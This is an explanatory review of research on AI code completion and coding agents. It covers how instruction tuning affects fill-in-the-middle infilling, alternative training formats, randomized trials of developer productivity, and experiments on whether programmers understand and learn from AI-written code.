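Chat assistants and agents have to follow requests. Developers usually teach models to do this through instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good responses. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects gap filling by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, which had between 1.3 and 33 billion parameters.

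Tuning made the models better at using written descriptions but usually worse at using the surrounding code. The tuned version scored lower than the untuned one in 18 of 21 comparisons on three sets of infilling tasks, all in fill-in-the-middle (FIM) format. It scored higher in all 14 comparisons on two sets of tasks in which the model continued code from a written description.

The size of the loss varied greatly. On SAFIM, a collection of 17,720 gaps in code written in four programming languages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell only from 48.0% to 46.4%, but the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.7% to 57.4%, and the largest DeepSeek model's fell from 64.3% to 11.0%. Some of the figures are unreliable, because the reported scores for the two smaller DeepSeek models on another set of tasks show large losses, while the paper's count of individual problems shows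 the tuned versions ahead.

The tuned models often failed by writing too much. Chang and colleagues examined 50 failures from each of several models. On one set of single-line gaps, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the base Qwen model's failures and 48% of the tuned model's. For example, a tuned model that only needs to fill in `range(3):` might also write the rest of the loop, which is already below the cursor.

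The researchers also tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves with public data and tested it at 12 points during tuning. Average infilling scores fell by only about 2%, less than in most of the official tuned models, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on how a developer tunes the model. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the researchers did not test agents, so the study can't show how large the loss is in current agents.

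### Editing the surrounding code

A low score on FIM tasks could mean that a tuned model has lost the ability to fill gaps, or only that it no longer handles the format well. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, tried a different format, which they call search-and-replace infilling. The model first copies the code around the cursor, then writes a new version of it. Suppose a programmer has put the cursor below the endless loop in `fetch_page` to add an error message:

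```text
(search)
    while True:
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    (code to complete)
(replace)
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    raise ConnectionError("gave up after 3 attempts")
```

An ordinary FIM model can only add the last line, which the program would never reach because the loop above it never ends. Search-and-replace lets the model correct the loop as well. Coding agents often edit files the same way, but they can take many steps, while this method needs only one response.

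The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder base models on 20,000 search-and-replace examples, 60,000 general instructions and 100 safety examples. The results for the 32-billion-parameter versions on SAFIM suggest that format explains part of the loss:

| Model | Format of the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | FIM | 70.0% |
| Official tuned version | Request in ordinary language | 38.5% |
| Official tuned version | Search-and-replace | 54.4% |
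| Newly trained version | Search-and-replace | 69.9% |

Compared with an ordinary request, changing the format recovered about half of the official tuned model's loss in gap filling. The newly trained model matched the base model, but it started from the base model, not the official tuned version. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can teach a model to follow instructions without the model losing its ability to fill gaps. It does not show that a tuned model can regain that ability after losing it.

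Zhang and colleagues' model beat its base model on four of five completion benchmarks, not on all five as they state. It scored 61.6% against 25.7% on ExecRepoBench, led by less than three points on three others, and was 0.1 points behind on SAFIM. In another test, the researchers put errors into the code near each gap. The new model produced exactly the right code in 33.0% of cases and the base model in none, but the base model could not have succeeded because the FIM format does not allow changes outside the gap.

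The new format was about as fast as FIM for models of the same size. But it helped larger models more than smaller ones, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had trouble with it. This limits its use in completion, where developers choose small models for speed. The format also gives the programmer more to check, since accepting one suggestion can now change existing lines.

### Giving a completion model an instruction

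Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, kept the FIM format and added a fourth part to it. Besides the prefix, suffix and middle, each training example contains a short instruction with its own marker. A programmer could write the instruction as a specially marked comment:

```python
        except ConnectionError:
            #! wait one second before trying again
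```

A normal FIM model treats this as just another comment in the prefix. The new method separates it from the code so the model can learn to treat it as a request. For training, the researchers removed one to three lines from each of about 123,000 code samples and had GPT-4.1 describe the missing lines. They trained a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

With instructions, the models solved an average of 94.7% of 312 short problems, up from 87.8%. On 256 harder gaps from real repositories, the average rose from 14.7% to 20.7%. These averages use the instruction position that worked best for each model. Without an instruction, the same versions did at least as well as the base models. When the instruction came before the prefix, the Qwen version scored lower on the short problems than its base model did, whether or not the base model was given an instruction.

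The separate part seems to have made the difference. When the researchers trained the DeepSeek model on the same instructions written as ordinary comments, it solved 79.0% of the short problems, compared with 84.6% for the base model and 93.6% for the new method. They also tested the models on 100 notes that developers had left in their code and later replaced with working code. The new models' suggestions were slightly closer to what the developers wrote. Another language model rated the suggestions on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.43 to 2.60 for DeepSeek and from 2.39 to 2.79 for Qwen.

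The test most relevant to control used instructions that contradicted the surrounding code. The DeepSeek base model followed 54.4% of them, and the new version followed 80.9%. A programmer who wants something other than the most predictable code is therefore more likely to get it by asking. The disadvantage is that the new version is also more likely to follow a mistaken instruction.

### Filling gaps as preparation for agent work

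FIM can also help to train agents. Wang and colleagues compare an agent's step to a function call. The code before a call to `fetch_page` establishes which page the program needs, the function does its work elsewhere and returns a result, and the code after the call uses that result. Similarly, an agent starts from a history, takes an action, receives an observation from outside the model and continues. The researchers reasoned that practice in reconstructing missing functions from the code that uses them would prepare a model for this cycle of action and observation.

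Standard FIM removes random pieces of text. Their method removes the bodies of whole functions, and sometimes of two or three related ones. It scores each function for complexity, *H*, using its length, branches and nesting, and for how well the rest of the file reveals what it does, *I*. The two scores combine as

*HI* / (*H* + *I*)

which is high only if both are high. One example function has *H* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.48, giving 0.192 / 0.88 ≈ 0.22, well above the cut-off of 0.08. A further penalty lowers the score of functions that the surrounding code does too little to explain. The seven-line `fetch_page` would not qualify, because the method uses only functions of 10 to 200 lines.

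Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote an explanation and a replacement for each missing function. The researchers trained on about 400,000 of these examples, taken from 968 Python repositories, then trained the models on recorded agent runs as usual. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved:

| Model | Agent training | Without the FIM stage | With the FIM stage |
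|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | R2E-Gym | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SWE-Smith | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | R2E-Gym | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | SWE-Lego | 31.8% | 35.0% |

The gain appears in every row, but most of the differences are about three points, and repeated tests of the same model varied by 1 to 1.5 points. R2E-Gym had reported 19.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model without an FIM stage, which is higher than the 17.8% reported here with one. The evidence therefore supports a small benefit for small research models, but it doesn't show whether the much stronger agents that companies sell would also benefit.

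Further experiments suggest that the gap filling itself contributed. About half of the gain remained without Gemini's explanations, and about a third remained when functions were chosen at random. The improvement was greatest on the 88 tasks that required changes to several functions in one file, where the success rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7%. That fits the theory, but the pattern did not appear in a second, smaller set of tasks.

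The FIM stage also changed how the 14-billion-parameter agent worked. On solved tasks, it made an average of 7.4 edits, up from 3.3, and took 23.6 steps, up from 15.1. It also ran more tests and corrected itself more often. The person in charge probably has a longer log to read and more choices to find in it, even when the final change is better.

### Whether the designs compete

Completion training and agent training can interfere with each other in one model, because training for one task may weaken skills it does not exercise. Instruction tuning usually made models worse at filling gaps in code. Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that models were worse at following instructions right after the fill-in-the-middle (FIM) stage, and did not test them until after agent training. Agent training also lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary code writing,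 from 37.2% to 24.1%. When the FIM stage came first, the score fell only to 35.2%.

That last result, and the successful mixtures of gap filling and instructions, suggest that much of the competition comes from the choice of training data and format. Better prediction of ordinary code can also help agents directly. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first trained an existing model further on code, and that the better it became at predicting text, the better it performed after reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

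The two designs can therefore support each other during training. It is less certain that one finished model can do both jobs well, since none of the four studies tested the same model on gap filling and on whole agent tasks. Even if one model could, a company might still use a small model for fast completions and a larger one for agent tasks, which can take minutes.

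## Controlled experiments on speed and finished tasks

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench measure how well an agent works alone. To find out whether a tool helps the person using it, researchers run randomized trials, in which chance decides who may use the tool, or for which tasks. With enough people and tasks, this spreads skill and difficulty fairly evenly, so a large difference between results with and without the tool probably comes from the tool.

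The early trials, which tested completion and similar tools, found large gains. Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that developers with Copilot were 56% faster than those without it at writing a very basic JavaScript web server that passed tests they could see. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that most software work is quite different from this task and that the model's training data probably contained many similar servers. They also cite a 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues, in which AI tools gave a 21% speed-up, again on an artificial task.

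Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), average productivity rose by 26%, but most of the gain went to junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Workplace experiments like this usually count lines of code, commits or pull requests. A tool can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code or leading people to split their pull requests.

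All these trials tested completion or chat. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* points out that none tested agents, so they can't show what an agent does for a programmer at the end of 2026.

### Copilot and an agent compared

Chen and colleagues ran the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents, in April and May 2025. They recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used an agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order, on tasks of the same type.

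Some students fixed bugs, such as a file reader in an astronomy package that rejected lower-case commands. Others added a feature, such as a dark-mode switch for the plotting package matplotlib, or collected and analysed data, such as house sales in a Hawaiian town. OpenHands had already failed to solve the bug and data tasks by itself, so the study mostly tested what a person and an agent could do together on work the agent could not finish alone.

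| Measure | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| The same, including the agent's working time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The first result is an increase of 35 percentage points, not 35% as the paper says. Correct solutions more than doubled, from about 5 in 20 to 12 in 20. If the tools were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

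The time results are weaker. They cover only correct solutions, and therefore only about five sessions with Copilot. Nobody solved the data tasks with Copilot, so the two averages also come from different mixes of tasks. The researchers counted the whole session with Copilot, but with OpenHands they counted only the gaps between the agent's last action before a message from the user and its first action afterwards. A student who read the finished code and sent no further message was therefore counted as spending no time reading it. The students also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". The agent halved the attention a correct solution required, but a programmer saves time only by doing something else during the wait.

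The students reported clearly less mental effort with OpenHands, and most strongly agreed that it let them accomplish things they could not have done with Copilot. Their answers showed no clear preference on speed, satisfaction or staying absorbed in the work. A small majority (55%) understood Copilot's output better. The students rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, but they tended to prefer to keep using Copilot.

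Recordings and logs help explain these answers. With either tool, students usually pasted the task description into a chat window and let the model write the first version. With Copilot, they then had to install the right packages, run the code and copy error messages back into the chat, and one spent about eight minutes on installation alone. OpenHands did this work itself, while students typed requests such as "Hey run this code" and asked which files had changed. They sometimes learned only afterwards how the agent had carried out the task. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected ten files of more than a thousand lines each.

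The Copilot students had completions, chat and an agent mode whose edits they had to approve. They relied mainly on chat, so the study compares a tool that left most of the steps to the user with one that carried them out. It can't show how an agent compares with inline completion. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company that makes OpenHands. Since the students were new to agents and used models from early 2025, the results may not apply to experienced agent users with the tools of late 2026.

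### Experts working on their own projects

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied 16 developers working on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average and received $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they couldn't use even completions from a language model. The trial therefore compares allowing all AI tools with allowing none, and can't separate the effects of completion from those of agents.

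The 246 tasks took about two hours each, and the researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues found *S* = +19%, meaning that tasks took longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. A simple comparison of averages gave +34%, but by chance the AI tasks were slightly harder, and the lower figure corrects for that.

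The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. A task that takes an hour without AI would take 46 minutes by their forecast, 48 minutes by their later estimate, and 71 minutes by the study's measurements. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

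The researchers labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew better. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test each one separately. The recordings make inexperience with Cursor a less likely explanation, since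 the researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

In 16.4% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developer didn't use it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* adds that the agent had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively rather than letting it work alone. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Their result can't support the claim that AI slows down experts at the end of 2026.

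### Why the follow-up gave no reliable estimate

The team began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data were an unreliable measure of how AI affected developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

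The greater problem was that the trial missed some developers and tasks. More developers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

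A trial can miss a benefit of AI if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the others to 20 minutes each, which reduces the total from 600 minutes to 400. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

The remaining tasks had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always equivalent.

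METR (2026) nevertheless concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the trial probably underestimated the time saved. It relied mainly on conversations with participants, and described the trial data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change. This seems fair. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they valued the tools, but people can value a tool for saving effort as well as time.

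In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. That pattern fits METR's explanation, though TFD gave no measure of uncertainty and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range. Because this estimate bases the missing gains on the observed ones, it can't represent a task that falls from 20 hours to 2.

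### Experiments with 2026 models

One way around the selection problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

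Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so the people most attached to it had no reason to decline to take part. But this also meant there was no unaided group, so the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also used only one task, whose result an agent can measure itself. The newer model might help less with work in a large repository, where reviewers also care about style and future maintenance.

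Results about a particular tool can quickly become outdated. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants recreated maps from news articles, some of them using Copilot. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code. It completed two of the three without help and the third with some guidance, in less time than the Copilot users took. This was not a randomized trial, and only the participants' times included writing the request. The comparison suggests that the Copilot results no longer describe the best available tools, but it doesn't measure how much time a programmer would save.

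*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents helped people complete tasks but harmed their understanding of the code, so success at a task does not show how much the programmer learned from it.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their completion times by about 39 percentage points, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

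This mistake is easy to make in ordinary work because a developer does each task once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Some developers also said that AI made the work less tiring, which may have made it feel shorter. Chen and colleagues' students did not make the same mistake as a group. They reported much less mental effort with the agent but no clear gain in speed, and the total times for correct solutions were similar.

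Workers have continued to report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick to do. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand but that nobody needed much.

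Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people invited by email replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Still, the 2025 error can't be used to correct the 2026 answers, because the tools have changed and nobody has measured these respondents' actual speed.

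### Why the results differ

| Comparison | People and work | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot or no AI, early trial | Developers writing a small new program | Speed | 56% faster |
| AI or no AI at three companies | 4,867 developers at work | Productivity | 26% higher |
| OpenHands or Copilot, spring 2025 | 20 students on set tasks | Correct solutions | 60% against 25% |
| AI or no AI, early 2025 | 16 experts on their own projects | Time | 19% more |
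| AI or no AI, from August 2025 | 57 developers on their own projects | Time | 18% less (returning) and 4% less (new), both uncertain |
| Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, 2026 | One optimisation task | Time to equal performance | 1.8 times as fast |

The two experiments from the first half of 2025 appear to conflict because they made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared two AI tools, while Becker and colleagues compared working with AI to working without it. An agent could do better than Copilot and still slow down an expert. The age of the models explains little of the difference in results, since OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many of the experts used the same model.

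Familiarity with the code probably explains more. A student who had never studied matplotlib's structure could add a feature to it with the agent's help. The experts already knew where to look and what to change, so the agent helped them less. The same pattern appeared among senior developers in the company trials. In Chen and colleagues' small sample, however, programmers with more general experience seemed to gain more from the agent.

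Results also depend on the choice of tasks, because a set task describes what counts as finished, while a mature project has many requirements that nobody puts in the request. The agent's change to `fetch_page` passed its test, but a reviewer on an established project might still have rejected it. In early evidence from Becker and colleagues, agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main functionality of a change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

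Researchers also define productivity differently. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but developers also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

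## Controlled experiments on whether people understand the code

In Chen and colleagues' study, students solved more tasks with an agent than with Copilot, but the researchers did not test what they knew about the code afterwards. Of several experiments published in 2026 that did, some measured whether people understood code they had just produced, others whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere, and others whether the code felt like theirs.

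A programmer can have any one of these without the others, and each helps with a different job. Someone who understands the new `fetch_page` knows that it raises a `ConnectionError` after the third failure, and can check during review whether the functions that call it handle that error. Someone who has learned to handle network errors in general can repair a loop that nobody on the team remembers writing. Someone who feels that the function is theirs may be quicker to take responsibility when it fails, but the feeling won't help them find the fault. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) connected ownership with knowledge. They valued a sense of authorship, and those who knew their code deeply felt they could fix failures in live systems faster.

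### Writing a game or having an agent write it

*(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, is the most direct test of agents. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They worked on three files, which controlled the page's structure, its appearance and the game's logic.

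The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools. One group had an agent that edited the files, summarised its work and let the student accept or reject each change. The other group had a chatbot that could not see the files. The researchers instructed the chatbot to help only with syntax and to give generic snippets of at most five lines, so these students had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

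The students did not know that a test would follow. After submitting the game, they answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the short extracts that some questions included. A language model had adapted the questions to each student's program. The researchers expressed the difference between the groups as an effect size:

*d* = (chatbot group's mean − agent group's mean) / standard deviation

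The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 |

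Across the four rows, the agent group averaged about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The largest gap was in recognising their own code, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. That task mostly tests memory, and a working programmer can always open the file. The third row is stronger evidence of weaker understanding, because the students had the code in front of them and still often misjudged its purpose.

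The last row points the other way. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the game behaved. Both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so the second explanation seems at least as likely.

The agent users' games met more of the requirements, so they might have been asked harder questions. To check, the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Adding the accuracy of the first version to a model that already included the tool and the student's background knowledge hardly improved its predictions of comprehension, and the agent users' disadvantage remained.

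The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this. The two groups did about equally well, and a further model suggests why. It divides the agent's effect on the share of new requirements that students met into three parts:

6.5 + 17.7 − 20.4 = 3.8 percentage points

Starting with a better first version raised the agent users' scores by 17.7 points, but understanding it less well lowered them by 20.4. The remaining gain of 6.5 points came from neither, and both it and the total gain of 3.8 could easily be due to chance. These figures imply that agent users did roughly 14 points worse than other students whose first versions were equally good (6.5 − 20.4). But the experiment randomized only the tools, not how well each student understood the code, so the model can't prove that weaker understanding caused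 the loss. The agent users also had to switch, after only five minutes of practice, to a chatbot that the others already knew.

### Copied prompts and automatic acceptance

About 79% of the agent users' prompts copied the task's requirements. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65.4% on the comprehension questions, compared with 74.3% for the nine who translated a requirement into technical terms. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged slightly less than the copiers, at 63.5%, although Balepur and colleagues describe the copiers as having the lowest comprehension. Some students belonged to more than one of these groups.

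Students could also accept the agent's changes unread by sending another prompt. The six who did so averaged 61.5%, while the seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 77.7%. The second group had also done better on a web programming quiz before the task. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for those quiz scores, but it remains tentative because there were only 27 agent users. Even the file-by-file reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group, so reviewing changes may not fully replace writing the code.

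The students could tell when they understood less, since those who rated their own understanding lower also tended to score lower. The experts in the 2025 speed trial, by contrast, badly misjudged how AI affected their time. The agent users still found their tool more helpful and less demanding, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Even the chatbot group rated their wish to use an agent on new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated the option of switching between the two slightly higher, at 4.1.

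### Code from an ordinary chat assistant

Balepur and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot weaker than the ones programmers normally use. Their experiment therefore compares writing code with delegating it and does not show that chat in general preserves understanding. Two other experiments let participants ask for complete code.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted small errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen. A similar error in `fetch_page` might be `range(4)` in place of `range(3)`.

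Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80.0% in code from the assistant and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They took an estimated 32.5 seconds per error in their own code, 41.6 seconds in the assistant's and 87.2 seconds in the unfamiliar code. Writing prompts and checking the results therefore gave people much, but not all, of the understanding they would have gained by writing the code. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own work and 34.3% of those they found in the assistant's.

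The assistant cut average programming time on these small tasks from about 25 minutes to 15. Participants then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors and missed more of them. Three participants saw little difference in their understanding of such short programs but expected a greater difference with larger ones. Participants who kept more of the assistant's lines, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Similarly, the students who copied requirements understood less of their game.

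In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues studied 69 people, including 14 professional developers. Each participant worked on one task with any AI tools they liked, including Copilot in the editor, and another without AI. The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. Participants then answered questions about their code, which they could reread while answering. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

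This measures short-term understanding, although Martin-Lopez and colleagues call it "code ownership". The gap may be smaller than in the game experiment because people could consult the code. The comparison is also uneven because those who used AI had usually built more of the program and so had more to explain.

### Learning a skill for the next task

A programmer may understand a finished function without having learned enough to write or correct the next one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. According to Anthropic, which published an account of the study and sells coding tools, the participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio.

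The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, one was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half could use an assistant that saw their code and could produce a correct solution. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and nobody could use AI during it.

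The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI learned from the mistakes they had to fix themselves.

Recordings showed large differences within the AI group:

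| How people used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
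| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The engineers in the first three rows scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those in the first row let the assistant write the code but still learned how it worked. However, the groups are tiny, and the 86% score comes from two people, too few to show that their method would work for everyone. The engineers also chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

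In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) examined how long such differences last. They had 55 students complete three short tasks in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about them, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot little in those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. The questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions, so the scores reflect both learning and memory of the code.

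Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study in which AI improved the performance of beginners learning Python without significantly affecting what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

### Feeling that the code is one's own

Bergh and Vassar asked participants how much of the submitted work was their own. The ChatGPT users said 45%, and the web-search users said 81%. Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) examined how this sense of ownership changes. In their experiment, *Whose Code Is It?*, which Camargo cites on accountability, each participant worked with an assistant that offered minimal help, one that made substantial suggestions and one that generated complete code.

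Programmers felt less that the code belonged to them with each increase in help. Their sense that it expressed their identity stayed about the same between the first two assistants, then fell sharply when AI generated everything. Their sense of responsibility had already dropped when the assistant made substantial suggestions, though it never disappeared. The more the AI contributed, the less comfortable they were claiming ownership to technical reviewers. They were equally willing to describe how they had made the code and to answer for it, however much the AI contributed.

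People can accept responsibility for code that doesn't feel like theirs or that they don't understand. In *Is This Code Mine?*, 17 of 33 students felt responsible for defects in their applications, but six of those 17 said they could not modify the code without the agent. Among all 33, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague. The students credited themselves with a median of half the ideas but only a fifth of the code.

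In 10 of the 14 pairs who had built the applications, the student with more commits felt more ownership of the code than their partner did, but the researchers found no clear difference in how well the two said they knew it. Directing the agent may have made the code feel more personal without teaching the student much about it, so a developer who claims code as their own may still be unable to repair it.

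### Whether inline completion preserves understanding

None of these experiments compares inline completion with an agent. Balepur and colleagues tested an agent against a restricted chatbot, and Oertel and colleagues say they covered neither agents nor completion. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's chat with its agent among 24 developers working on unfamiliar existing code. The agent cut average task time by 61.7%, and the developers moved from active collaboration towards passive supervision. This shift towards supervision could reduce understanding, but neither group relied on inline completion.

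Completion probably preserves more understanding than an agent does, because the programmer usually chooses where to write, begins the line and sees how each suggestion fits the surrounding code, as in the retry example. Oertel and colleagues' results fit this view, since people understood code best when they had written it and least when they had played no part in producing it. Seven of their participants asked for smaller pieces of code so that they could keep up. The students with the restricted chatbot also worked with short snippets and understood their games well, but they had to adapt those snippets by hand, while a completion is already adapted to the file and the programmer only has to press Tab.

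Completion may also weaken understanding. Lyu and colleagues' survey showed that many programmers accept suggestions after only a glance, and a long series of short suggestions can form a function that nobody has considered as a whole. If people learn by correcting their own mistakes, a tool that supplies the right line before they make a mistake removes some of that practice. Completion also does not answer questions, so a programmer who accepts `range(3):` without knowing what happens after the third failure has to look elsewhere for an explanation, while an agent's user can ask in the same window.

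The closest evidence comes from experiments with Copilot, and it is inconclusive. Martin-Lopez and colleagues found slightly weaker understanding when participants could use Copilot, but those participants could also use ChatGPT and other tools. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people working on an existing code base performed better with Copilot but understood the code no better. Those who checked their work often understood more. The Qiao study did not show that Copilot reduced understanding, and Copilot includes chat, so the results may not reflect completion alone.

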